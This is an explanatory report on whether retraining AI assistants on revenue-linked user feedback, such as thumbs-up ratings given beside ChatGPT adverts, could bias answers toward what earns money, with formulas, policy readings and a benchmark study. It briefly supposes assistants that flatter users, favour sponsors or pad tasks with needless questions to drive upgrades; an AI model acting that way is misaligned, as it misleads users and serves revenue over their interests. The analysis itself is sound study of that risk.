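# Can retraining on revenue-linked user feedback bias an AI assistant?

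## How assistants learn from use and how they earn money

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make them keep records of how people use them, and may train later versions on some of those records. Several of these companies also earn money from the same conversations, through subscriptions, adverts or sales. Training on these records could therefore lead to commercial bias, a systematic shift in answers towards what earns money for the provider or its advertisers that is larger than the benefit to users can explain. This could happen even if nobody at the company asked for it.

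Suppose a freelance designer on ChatGPT's free plan asks which accounting software would suit a two-person business. ChatGPT compares four products, and an advert below the answer, labelled as sponsored, offers three free months of one of them. The designer is pleased and presses the thumbs-up button. This example is invented but realistic. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its advertising business in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it listed people "choosing software for their business" among its users. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumbs-up, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

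An engineer cannot tell from the thumbs-up alone whether the designer liked the comparison or the discount. If training treats the click as praise for the comparison, the next model becomes very slightly more likely to give similar answers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so small effects in the same direction can add up.

### How a model learns from its users

A company first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* means training that model further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as well-written replies to customers' questions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the same internal numbers that the first round of training adjusted, so its effects carry over into every later conversation.

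*Preference learning* is fine-tuning a model on people's judgements. People compare two answers to the same question, or rate a single answer, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. It works partly because most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

Human judgement is slow and costly, so engineers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to imitate it. The reward model learns from many past ratings to predict how highly people would rate a new answer, and the engineers then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Unless they also supply the circumstances of each rating, the reward model receives only the conversation and the score, so it cannot distinguish a high rating given for a good answer from one given because the user liked an offer shown beside it.

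A *deployment log* is a record of real conversations with an assistant and of what users did next. It can include ratings, repeated questions, clicks and return visits. Unlike paid raters, who follow the company's instructions, these users react to the whole product, including its prices, limits and adverts.

In an *A/B test*, a company gives two versions of a product to two randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the version. Companies can use such tests to choose which model to release, so a measure such as the share of users who come back can shape an assistant even if it never enters the training data.

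Which conversations a company may train on depends on the type of customer. OpenAI may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. When a Claude user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's identity and may train on the conversation.

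Under these rules, adverts may be more common in the conversations OpenAI can train on by default than in ChatGPT use as a whole, which matters for the designer's case. OpenAI shows adverts only on its Free and Go plans, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Both are plans for individuals, so OpenAI can train on every conversation with an advert by default. A good deal of advert-free use is by businesses, and OpenAI does not train on that by default.

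### Where the money comes from

Assistants first earned money through subscriptions. Users pay a monthly fee for better models and higher usage limits, and companies pay per account or by usage. According to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, before it had put any adverts in ChatGPT. The Information reported that the vast majority of ChatGPT's then nearly 900 million weekly users did not subscribe, and that OpenAI expected to take in $110 billion from non-paying users through 2030.

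Usage limits are one way to turn free users into paying ones, since a person who runs out of free messages can wait or upgrade. OpenAI has also tied the limit to advertising. Users who do not want adverts can upgrade to the Plus or Pro plan, or stay on the Free plan with fewer messages a day.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of a single provider that sets the answer quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. In the model, adverts make the service less useful to customers, but better service makes the adverts worth more. When the provider offers plans with some advertising beside advert-free ones, it gives the middle plans lower quality than it would if it sold only subscriptions. A weak middle plan makes the top plan's customers less willing to switch down, so the provider can charge them more for an unchanged service. Some people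 on plans with full advertising gain, because without advertising they would have had no useful service. These results are theoretical and assume the provider has no rivals. If real providers behave at all like this, though, a user's rating depends partly on how the company designed its price list, because that design affected the quality of the answer.

Shopping is a smaller and newer source of revenue. A provider can take a commission, a share of the price, when somebody buys through the assistant. OpenAI took its first steps toward this in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, according to Digiday's *How Black Friday and Cyber Monday could ‘fast track’ OpenAI’s ad plan*.

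Adverts have grown fastest. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and, depending on settings, to earlier chats. According to the guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), advertisers describe the conversations they want in a hint of up to 280 characters. They then compete in what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a score for how well the advert fits. The highest total wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's total. For example, a software firm that bids $3 a click with a fit score of 0.8 has a total of 2.4, which beats a rival that bids $4 with a fit score of 0.5 and has a total of 2.0. The firm pays $2.50 a click, because 2.50 times 0.8 is 2.0.

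OpenAI tells advertisers how often people saw an advert, clicked on it and completed a "conversion", such as a purchase on the advertiser's own site. By the end of August 2026, most campaigns were bidding per click or for outcomes. For those campaigns, what OpenAI earns from a conversation depends heavily on what the user does after reading the answer.

OpenAI began testing adverts for logged-in adults in the United States on February 9, 2026, and said they would not influence answers. On March 26 it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On May 5 it introduced a self-service tool for buying adverts and the option to pay per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By August 11 it had launched adverts in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On August 31 OpenAI reported that its advertising business had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion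 and that adverts were available in over 40 countries.

A run rate projects recent income over twelve months, so $1 billion a year means about $83 million a month at the time of measurement. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate for ChatGPT ads at $3 billion in early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. The higher figure came after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that the pace might not last.

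OpenAI is aiming much higher. It told investors to expect $2.5 billion from adverts in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The 2026 target looks out of reach. If adverts earned at the $1 billion annual rate from launch until the end of August, and at the $3 billion rate from then until New Year, they would bring in about $1.6 billion in 2026. That is under 5 per cent of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI projected for its whole business this year. Advertising revenue therefore still creates much less pressure than revenue from subscriptions and business customers, though that pressure is rising quickly.

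Other large companies have taken different positions:

- Google has tested adverts in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and is hiring a director to build them for the Gemini app using context from several messages, as Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reported on December 7.
- Microsoft sells advert formats made for its Copilot assistant and describes using signals from the conversation to make them more relevant, Ji and colleagues note.
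- Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise adverts across its apps, according to the same authors.
- Amazon announced in February 2025 that members of Prime, its paid delivery and media scheme, would get the Alexa+ assistant at no extra charge, which ties the assistant to a shop.
- Anthropic mocked OpenAI's move into advertising in its first Super Bowl campaign, as Yang (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads' Annualised Revenue Run Rate Reaches $1 Billion*, a report in Chinese, recalled.

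The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), so Google's plans concern a very large audience.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that revenue could influence a model through its training data is older than adverts in ChatGPT. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, pointed out that companies rely on human feedback to make assistants useful and safe. If a company trains on answers that contain unmarked sponsored text, the model may "forget" that somebody paid for the text and go on favouring the sponsor. If the company deletes the sponsored text, users' replies refer to something that is no longer there, and the model may learn to make things up. They called the handling of such data an unsolved problem.

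They were thinking mainly of adverts woven into the answer itself. ChatGPT's adverts sit below the answer, so in the designer's case the text of the answer can be entirely free of sponsorship. Only the designer's reaction can carry the influence. That makes the path to commercial bias longer, and it helps to break it into premises:

1. Making money changes what the deployment log contains, or how users rate it.
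2. The company trains later models on those logs.
3. Training carries the change into the model's answers.
4. Later training and checks do not remove it.

If all four premises hold, and the change described in the first favours what earns money, a later model will show commercial bias that nobody requested. If any one premise fails, this conclusion does not follow. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent. An assistant could still be biased if a premise failed, because a company can deliberately instruct it to favour a sponsor.

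The first premise is plausible, but the direction of the effect is uncertain. A discount might raise the rating of the answer above it. An advert might equally lower the rating. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advert for a product that users had asked about reduced their trust in the AI. Adverts may also change what people type. In a survey of 1,000 American users that Ji and colleagues also cite, 27 per cent said adverts would make them less willing to use personalisation, although what people say in surveys is a weak guide to what they do. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its pilot had no impact on measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about the average conversation, but ratings may still have moved for the particular answers that attracted adverts. Those answers matter here because OpenAI matches adverts to topics, so any effect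 could be concentrated in some kinds of answer, whereas adverts placed at random would affect the ratings of all kinds alike.

The effect is also limited by how many users see adverts. Fewer than 20 per cent of Free and Go users saw one on a given day in March, according to the technology site Doolpa in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026). The figure is second-hand and predates the expansion abroad, and the share may have grown since.

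Company policies allow what the second premise describes, but they do not show that it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they *may* train on rated conversations. Neither commits to using a thumbs-up as a reward, and a company could leave out every conversation that carried an advert. OpenAI does not specify on its help page whether the conversation it keeps after a thumbs-up includes the advert, or any note that one appeared.

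Whether training picks up the change depends on how large and consistent it is. Suppose that about 10 per cent of answers get a thumbs-up, and that a matching advert adds one percentage point. With a thousand answers with a matching advert and a thousand without, chance alone typically moves the gap between them by about 1.3 points, which would hide the effect. With a million of each, chance moves it by only about 0.04 points, and a reward model could learn the difference reliably, because more data reduces noise but doesn't remove a consistent error. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was withdrawn, showed that user reactions can alter a deployed assistant, but that case did not involve adverts.

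The fourth premise may fail because user ratings are only one part of training. After training on them, a company can fine-tune the model on the judgements of paid raters who never see an advert, and it can test the model before release. Such a test catches commercial bias only if it is designed to, and Wu and Bao found no agreed way to measure that bias.

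## Which feedback signals are linked to revenue

Commercial bias can begin only if making money changes the deployment log, either because users react differently or because different users leave records. Some of these effects are easy to spot, such as a click on an advert, which is clearly not a rating of the answer above it. Others, such as the designer's thumbs-up, look exactly like ordinary praise.

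### A test for revenue-linked signals

A *revenue-linked signal* is a user reaction or usage measure whose value depends partly on how the product makes money. A signal is revenue-linked if its recorded value would differ, on average, for the same user, question and answer under a different commercial arrangement, such as one with no advert, a higher message limit or a different price.

The test has to compare averages for many users who saw the advert and many similar users who did not, because nobody can replay one person's conversation without the advert.

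Four kinds of signal meet the test:

- *Direct signals* are events that bring in money or lead straight to it, such as a click on an advert, a purchase or an upgrade to a paid plan.
- *Proxy signals* are usage measures that tend to rise and fall with revenue, such as return visits, session length and retention, which is the share of users who come back after a set period.
- *Contaminated labels* are ratings meant to measure answer quality that an advert, offer, price or usage limit also affected.
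- *Selection effects* come from who leaves records, and how many. Every rating in a log can be accurate while the log as a whole over-represents some users.

A direct signal, such as a click on an advert, can bring in several dollars. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*, a guide for advertisers, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $4 a click, two clicks would bring in as much as a month of ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 in the United States. A purchase on the advertiser's site may bring OpenAI no immediate revenue, because in one type of campaign OpenAI aims adverts at likely buyers but still charges for clicks. However, the purchase gives the advertiser a reason to keep bidding.

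Direct signals can also reward worse answers. Suppose a free plan allows ten messages, and a new model asks one unnecessary clarifying question per task, so that each task takes three messages instead of two. Users now reach the limit during their fourth task instead of after their fifth. Some of them upgrade, so an A/B test that counts upgrades could favor the new model even though it is more tiresome to use.

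Whether longer sessions bring in more revenue depends on the user's plan. On a plan with adverts, they tend to earn more because each further answer is another place to show an advert. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten messages as for two hundred, while each extra answer adds to the provider's computing costs. An engineer who rewards long sessions on both plans is therefore also rewarding behaviour that raises costs without raising revenue from flat-fee subscribers.

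With contaminated labels, the size of the effect matters less than whether it differs between answers. Preference learning depends on comparisons, and for two answers A and B:

measured gap = gap in quality + (commercial effect on A − commercial effect on B)

If an advert raises the thumbs-up rate of both answers by one percentage point, the gap between them stays the same, so the advert doesn't bias training toward either. If it appears mostly beside one answer, part of its effect remains in the measured gap.

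### Which links count as unintentional

A company may choose to optimize an assistant for revenue, for example by rewarding it for clicks or releasing whichever model leads to the most upgrade purchases. A shift towards what sells would then be intentional, even if nobody had approved any particular answer.

A company may instead choose a proxy because it predicts revenue. The company then intends to make money, but it may not intend the effects on the assistant's answers. Managers who want users to return do not necessarily want the assistant to flatter those users or to recommend software with a generous free trial.

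The reason for choosing the proxy also matters. Meta, for example, trained an assistant on a user reaction that predicts retention. A company could choose such a signal because returning users are profitable or because it believes they are satisfied. In the second case, any link to revenue that the company overlooked is unintentional. The model could be the same either way, so outsiders would need records of the decision to know the company's reason.

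Contamination is fully unintentional when engineers want to measure the quality of answers and nobody notices that something commercial is affecting the measurement. It is no longer fully unintentional if a company learns that discounts are raising its ratings and still trains on those ratings without correcting them, because the company has then accepted the bias.

OpenAI ruled out one proxy for revenue in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published before the first advert appeared: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised to put user trust and experience above revenue. The document's five principles do not mention retention or return visits, both of which can rise while time spent stays flat.

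### Applying the test to hard cases

**A thumbs-up from a user pleased by a discount** is a contaminated label if the thumbs-up would have been less likely without the offer. The benefit came from the advertiser's offer, but training would credit it to the wording of the answer. A later user could then get the same kind of answer without a discount. The case looks harmless because the first user really did benefit.

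When a subscriber renews because the answers are good, the renewal is a direct revenue signal because it is a payment. It is also good evidence of quality, and a company should not ignore it. The main risk is selection, since only subscribers can renew. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to write code every day may want different things from someone who uses it twice a week for recipes without a subscription. Training a model to increase renewals would mostly fit it to the programmer's preferences.

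A user who gets a sound answer but runs out of messages before asking a follow-up question may press thumbs-down because of the limit. The rating is then lower than the answer deserves. If the answer was so vague that the user needed the follow-up, though, the complaint is partly fair. Developers can't tell which reason applies from a log that contains only the rating.

This last case also matters for adverts, because OpenAI lets users on the Free plan switch adverts off if they accept a lower message limit. Those users may hit limits more often, and if frustrated users give lower ratings, answers in advert-free conversations on the Free plan will look worse than they are. Answers in conversations with adverts would look better by comparison, even if the adverts themselves pleased no one. This is an inference, and OpenAI has published no ratings that would confirm or refute it.

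A company without adverts still has revenue-linked signals. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compared the official positions of the main assistants in May, Anthropic has promised that Claude conversations will carry no sponsored links and no unsolicited product placements. That removes clicks on adverts and ratings affected by them, but leaves upgrades, renewals and complaints about usage limits.

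### How an advert changes judgements of the same answer

Experiments can test whether people can judge an answer separately from an advert beside it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 258 real conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs with one relevant advert. Each answer had four versions, with the advert before it, early in it, late in it or after it. The question, the answer and the advertised product stayed the same, but a language model reworded the advert to suit each position. A typical advert had 25 words and a typical answer 194.

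Students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China compared the versions two at a time. They saw every pair both with the advert marked as sponsored and with no marking. They answered six questions for each pair, which produced 18,576 judgements.

In one question, the researchers asked people which version better preserved the usefulness of the content *other than* the advert. If the advert didn't affect how people judged the answer, no position should have had an advantage. The researchers turned the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. The four scores in each row below add up to about 1, so 0.25 in every column would mean that position made no difference. The ratio of two scores gives the odds that people preferred one position to the other, leaving out ties.

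| Judgement | Before the answer | Early in it | Late in it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the answer, advert labelled | 0.227 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.440 |
| Helpfulness of the answer, advert unlabelled | 0.165 | 0.230 | 0.339 | 0.267 |
| Overall preference, advert labelled | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Overall preference, advert unlabelled | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.281 |
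| Likelihood of a click, advert labelled | 0.304 | 0.174 | 0.153 | 0.369 |
| Likelihood of a click, advert unlabelled | 0.288 | 0.188 | 0.199 | 0.325 |

When the advert was labelled, people were 2.7 times as likely to find the answer more helpful with the advert after it as with the advert early in the text. This may partly be a fair judgement, since an interruption makes any text harder to use. But interruption doesn't easily explain the effect of the label. When the adverts were unlabelled, people slightly favoured having the advert late in the answer over having it after the answer, at odds of about 1.3 to 1. When the same adverts were marked as sponsored, with the answers and positions unchanged, people favoured having the advert after the answer, at odds of about 2.6 to 1.

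These shifts were consistent, so collecting more judgements would not remove them. The researchers randomly split the conversations into halves and estimated the helpfulness scores separately in each. Reliability was 0.991 with labels and 0.952 without, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A model can also learn part of the pattern. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of the judgements and tested it on conversations it had not seen. Across all six questions, its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 40 to 51 per cent with labelled adverts and from 37 to 56 per cent with unlabelled ones. On helpfulness alone, it reached only about 40 per cent with labels and 42 per cent without, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three possible responses. So adverts affected judgements of the answer, but the effect was hard to predict for any single pair.

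Replacing people with AI raters would not necessarily help. The researchers also gave the comparisons to eight leading models, and even the most consistent one changed about a quarter of its choices when the two versions swapped places. Most also favoured the final position far more strongly than people did. For overall preference with a labelled advert, Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position a score of 0.846, compared with 0.364 from people. Showing an AI rater only the answer, without the advert, would avoid this problem.

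The benchmark has two important limits as evidence about ChatGPT. Every version contained an advert, so the benchmark cannot show whether an advert raises or lowers ratings compared with no advert. The readers were also judging other people's conversations and had no purchase of their own to make. A discount on software that somebody needs might have a much larger or different effect.

It also offers OpenAI some support. ChatGPT normally shows a labelled advert below the answer. Of the layouts tested, readers judged this one least harmful to the answer's usefulness and said they would be most likely to click on an advert there. OpenAI therefore has little commercial reason to move its adverts into the text while it keeps labelling them. Still, readers' judgements of the answer shifted even though the researchers had asked them to ignore how useful the advert was, an instruction ChatGPT users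 don't get when they press thumbs-up.

Users might not lower their ratings if an assistant started to favour a sponsor. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book under one of five conditions, some of which included a chatbot trying to persuade them to pick particular titles. Their confidence that the book suited them was high in every condition, with no significant difference between conditions. Ai and colleagues also cite a study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues, in which users often failed to recognise personalised adverts placed in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that an assistant is free of commercial influence.

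### OpenAI's case for separation

OpenAI's published design is the most detailed public test case for whether adverts can reach the log. OpenAI says that adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers. It also says that ChatGPT has no access to the adverts by default, and that clicking on, hiding or reporting an advert adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, the store of facts about a user that it can draw on in later chats.

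EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, from October 2026, described in more detail how this works. One system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching adverts, while a language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and suggests candidates. Filters remove unsuitable adverts, and an auction decides placement and price. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the chosen advert. If any of these steps fails or runs late, the user still gets the answer on time.

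This is strong protection while ChatGPT is writing. A model that has no information about an advert can praise the product in it only by coincidence. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports that Assad Awan, an OpenAI executive, made the same point on the company's podcast. Awan also ranked the company's priorities, putting user trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers, and revenue.

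The economics support that ranking for now. Subscribers and business customers still bring in far more revenue than adverts. They pay for answers they can rely on, and they could move to Claude or Gemini if ChatGPT began to favour advertisers, so a hidden bias that added a little advertising revenue could put much more subscription and business revenue at risk. OpenAI also promises that it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you", which covers both how it trains ChatGPT and how ChatGPT replies.

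Even if OpenAI keeps all of these promises, it would still need a way to measure what is most helpful. User ratings are one of the obvious candidates, and they come from people who *can* see the adverts.

A reward model that receives only the question, the answer and the rating will learn this average for each kind of answer:

average rating = p × (rating with an advert) + (1 − p) × (rating without one)

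p is the share of answers of that kind that appear with an advert. The designer's question might have two equally good answers, one comparing paid software and one explaining how to use a free spreadsheet. Without an advert, 10 per cent of users press thumbs-up for either answer. An advert with a good offer raises that to 11 per cent. If such adverts appear below 40 per cent of the software answers and 10 per cent of the spreadsheet answers, the logged thumbs-up rates will be 10.4 per cent for the software answers and 10.1 per cent for the spreadsheet answers.

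That gap of 0.3 points has nothing to do with quality, but the reward model can't attribute it to the advert, because the barrier that kept the advert away from the chat model also kept it out of the text of the log. If adverts instead annoyed people and lowered the rate to 9 per cent, the figures would be 9.6 and 9.9 per cent, and training would push ChatGPT away from commercial products. Keeping adverts away from the chat model while it answers does not prevent the bias in either case. To keep the effect of adverts out of the training data, engineers would need a record of which users saw an advert, and would have to use it.

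OpenAI appears to have a record of which chats carried adverts. According to its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI collects information about the adverts that Free and Go users view or engage with. Users can delete this advertising history without deleting their chats, and OpenAI then removes the history from its servers within 30 days. An engineer who wanted to remove the effect of adverts from those chats a year later might have no evidence of which ones had carried adverts.

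### Where a link could remain

Adverts could affect the log in at least three ways that OpenAI's documents don't rule out. All three are inferences from how the product works. OpenAI has not described any of them as a problem, and no published data show how large their effects are.

The first route is how OpenAI matches adverts to conversations. For users who allow personalised adverts, the information that OpenAI may use includes the current chat "including personalized model responses". Two answers to the same question could therefore attract different adverts later in the chat, which could give the software answer and the spreadsheet answer different values of p. If OpenAI matched adverts only to the user's question, their effect would largely cancel between the two answers. OpenAI does not specify whether the system also uses the answer directly above the advert. If it uses only earlier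 answers, this route would have a weaker effect, and only in longer conversations.

OpenAI keeps adverts out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, so this kind of contamination should be close to zero there. It should be greatest in conversations where people compare things to buy, which is also where commercial bias would do the most harm.

The "Ask ChatGPT" button is a second route. A user can press it to bring an advert into the conversation and ask questions about it. OpenAI states that advertisers do not influence these answers either. ChatGPT may refer back to the exchange in later chats if the user has allowed it to use chat history. If the user has also left training switched on, the published rules do not exclude the exchange from the training data.

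Even if ChatGPT's replies about adverts are perfectly fair, this gives companies that advertise an advantage over rivals that don't. An accounting firm that buys a million views will prompt some users to ask about its product, so later models would have more examples of conversations about that firm. Some of those conversations may be critical, so they won't necessarily lead to more recommendations, and very few people may press the button. Other users will type a question about "the offer below", which ChatGPT cannot see. The logs of their chats would be missing the advert they refer to, much like the gaps that Wu and Bao expected after a company deletes sponsored text.

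The third route is selection, because free users who decline adverts are likely to leave fewer records. They get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research, which produces long reports from many sources. If 900 of 1,000 people on the Free plan accept adverts and send 20 messages a day, while the other 100 decline them and send 10, the second group makes up 10 per cent of the users but only about 5 per cent of the messages.

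People who give up half their messages to avoid adverts probably dislike advertising more than most. They might also prefer answers that mention fewer products. If so, a log with too few of these people would make users in general look more comfortable with commercial content than they are.

When these users reach their limit, OpenAI may also show them a banner offering an upgrade or the option to turn adverts back on. Heavy ChatGPT users are the most likely to see it. Over time, the group that stays advert-free without paying may increasingly consist of light users, whose needs are different again.

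Other rules have opposing effects on the training data. OpenAI shows no adverts in Temporary Chats, a mode that leaves no history, and does not train on them, which keeps some advert-free conversations out of the data. Plus and Pro subscribers add many advert-free conversations, but only from people who can afford to pay. The overall effect could be to raise or lower the share of advert-free conversations in the log, and only OpenAI has the figures to work out which.

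OpenAI could make much of this unnecessary by stating that it excludes conversations with adverts from its training data, or that it corrects for the adverts' effect on ratings. The October 2026 version of its help page on adverts contains no such statement, and its training-data policy, last updated in March 2026, does not mention adverts.

The more recent *Europe privacy policy* mentions both model training and adverts, but does not make clear whether OpenAI trains its models on ads data. Under the policy, OpenAI may use personal data to "improve and develop" its services and conduct research. The examples include training models on what users share and using their reactions to adverts to improve the adverts. The policy gives a single list of data types for all of these uses, which includes "Usage Data (including ads data)".

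The more natural reading of OpenAI's privacy policy is that the company uses chats to improve the chat model and advertising data to improve advertising, because its examples divide that way. The policy could also be read as reserving the right to train ChatGPT on clicks. Privacy policies describe what a company may do, often in broad terms, so this one is poor evidence of what OpenAI's engineers actually do. Still, European users have no published promise that the two kinds of data will stay apart.

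The same policy shows that direct signals include purchases as well as clicks. OpenAI may receive information from advertisers about what users buy from them, and it uses this information to show more relevant adverts. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement tools and partnerships for advertisers. The advertising system is meant to choose adverts that lead to clicks and sales. If the same data reached the chat model's training, it would become a revenue-linked signal there too, even if nobody intended it.

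### The argument from incentives

The strongest public criticism of OpenAI's plan came from Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on its models. She resigned after two years as a researcher at the company, in the week it began testing adverts, and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. Hitzig did not object to advertising itself, accepting that AI is expensive to run and that adverts can help pay for it. She also expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's principles.

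Hitzig worried that OpenAI would later weaken its own rules, because a company that depends on advertising has a reason to do so whenever they cost it money, and it can rewrite principles it set for itself. Hitzig's example was Facebook, which promised its early users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then let those commitments erode. The stakes could be higher with ChatGPT, because people have told it about their health, relationships and beliefs on the assumption that it had nothing to sell them. Hitzig wanted binding rules with independent oversight, so that keeping the promise would not depend on the company's goodwill.

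Competition makes this argument stronger. *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (Battelle, 2026) pointed out that once advertisers could pay ChatGPT by the click, they could compare it directly with Google, Meta and Amazon. If ChatGPT's adverts perform worse than theirs, Battelle argued, OpenAI "will have no choice but to modify its products". Advertisers moving their budgets would be enough to cause this, even if OpenAI's managers remained just as principled.

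Events since February partly support both sides. OpenAI has moved quickly from charging for views to charging for clicks and aiming adverts at likely buyers. It has expanded to 89 countries and begun testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Battelle described this kind of pressure to change the product. But all the changes have been to the advertising, and OpenAI still promises that adverts do not influence answers. Hitzig's prediction was about later versions, when OpenAI might depend on this income, so a first year in which adverts earned a small share of its revenue is a weak test of it.

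Hitzig's argument is mainly about deliberate choices, such as a company deciding to relax a rule or pursue a profitable proxy. Accidental contamination could happen even in a company whose managers all sincerely wanted to keep adverts out of answers. But the company still has to choose whether to look for it. The search takes work and may mean withholding adverts from a random group of users for comparison, which costs revenue. A company that earns more from a slightly biased model has less reason to pay for a search that might force it to correct the model.

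*OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that users have no access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning, so they cannot check whether fine-tuning has tilted answers towards one product. Users can see that an advert is labelled and sits below the answer, but at present only OpenAI can find out whether a thumbs-up given beside that advert helped to train the next model.

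## How feedback and sponsored text in the logs change a model

A commercial influence on the deployment log matters only if training carries it into the model's weights. Companies can fit a reward model to users' ratings, fine-tune the assistant on answers that users liked, or fine-tune it on logged answers regardless of what users thought of them. Ratings such as the designer's thumbs-up can cause bias through the first two methods. The third method does not use ratings, so it passes on a commercial influence only when the answers themselves contain one.

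### Reward models that cannot see the advert

A simple formula for the rating of an answer is:

observed rating = quality + c × advert + noise

"Advert" is 1 if the user saw an advert beside the answer and 0 otherwise. The commercial term, c, is the average change in the rating that the advert causes, and it may be positive or negative. Noise covers everything else that affects the rating, such as the user's mood.

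A reward model that receives only the conversation and the rating has no record of whether an advert appeared, so it can predict ratings only from the text. Suppose adverts raise ratings because users like them, and they appear more often beside answers that name paid products. Naming a paid product then predicts a higher rating even if it doesn't improve the answer, and the reward model learns to score answers higher for it. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. An analysis that leaves out a cause attributes its effect to the included variables that are correlated with it.

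For a single feature, such as naming a paid product, the error is:

error = c × (advert share among answers with the feature − advert share among answers without it)

In the earlier example of the software and spreadsheet answers, this gives 1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.3, the gap between their thumbs-up rates.

The error disappears if either factor is zero. The difference in shares is zero when a company places adverts at random. The commercial term is zero if, within each kind of answer, adverts please some users and annoy others to the same extent. If discounts on software please people while adverts beside travel plans annoy them, the two effects may cancel across the whole log, but the reward model will still overrate software recommendations and underrate travel plans.

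The result is less clear when a company matches adverts only to the user's question. The effect of the adverts then cancels between answers to the same question, but a reward model learns from millions of different questions, most with only one rated answer. Questions about what to buy attract adverts, and their answers usually name products. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of the product names, the reward model needs plenty of shopping questions with answers that name no products. If the log contains few of those, the model may still attribute some of the question's effect to the names.

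Engineers then train the assistant to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In theory this changes the odds between two answers as follows, using a standard formula that also appears in work by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

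β is the strength of the penalty. Take the reward to be the log-odds of a thumbs-up, a common scale for probabilities. The software answer's logged rate of 10.4 per cent, against 10.1 per cent for the spreadsheet answer, is then an advantage of about 0.033. If the assistant gave the two answers equally often before training, a β of 1 moves the split to 50.8 against 49.2, which hardly anyone would notice. A β of 0.1 moves it to 58 against 42. So the same contaminated ratings can have a trivial or a visible effect, depending on a setting that engineers choose for other reasons.

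A real difference in quality would easily outweigh an error of this size. If users without adverts liked the spreadsheet answer two points more often, it would still score higher. Contamination therefore matters most when answers are about equally good, and rival products are often close in quality.

### Fine-tuning on the answers users liked

A company can also skip the reward model and fine-tune the assistant only on the answers that users liked. Users' choices already filter some image training data in a similar way. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training other models, consists of the enlarged pictures.

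Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer repeats this many times. In their mathematical model, a generator produces K outputs and a user picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, a number for how much users like it. The developer trains the next generator on the picks alone. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the selectors' expected reward, measured as the average of e^r, rises each round by at least:

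(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) ÷ (highest possible e^r)

The variance appears because selection can change the mix of outputs only if users like some more than others. As long as they do, each round shifts the mix towards the outputs they prefer. The process ends only when users like all the remaining outputs equally, and those are the outputs with the highest reward.

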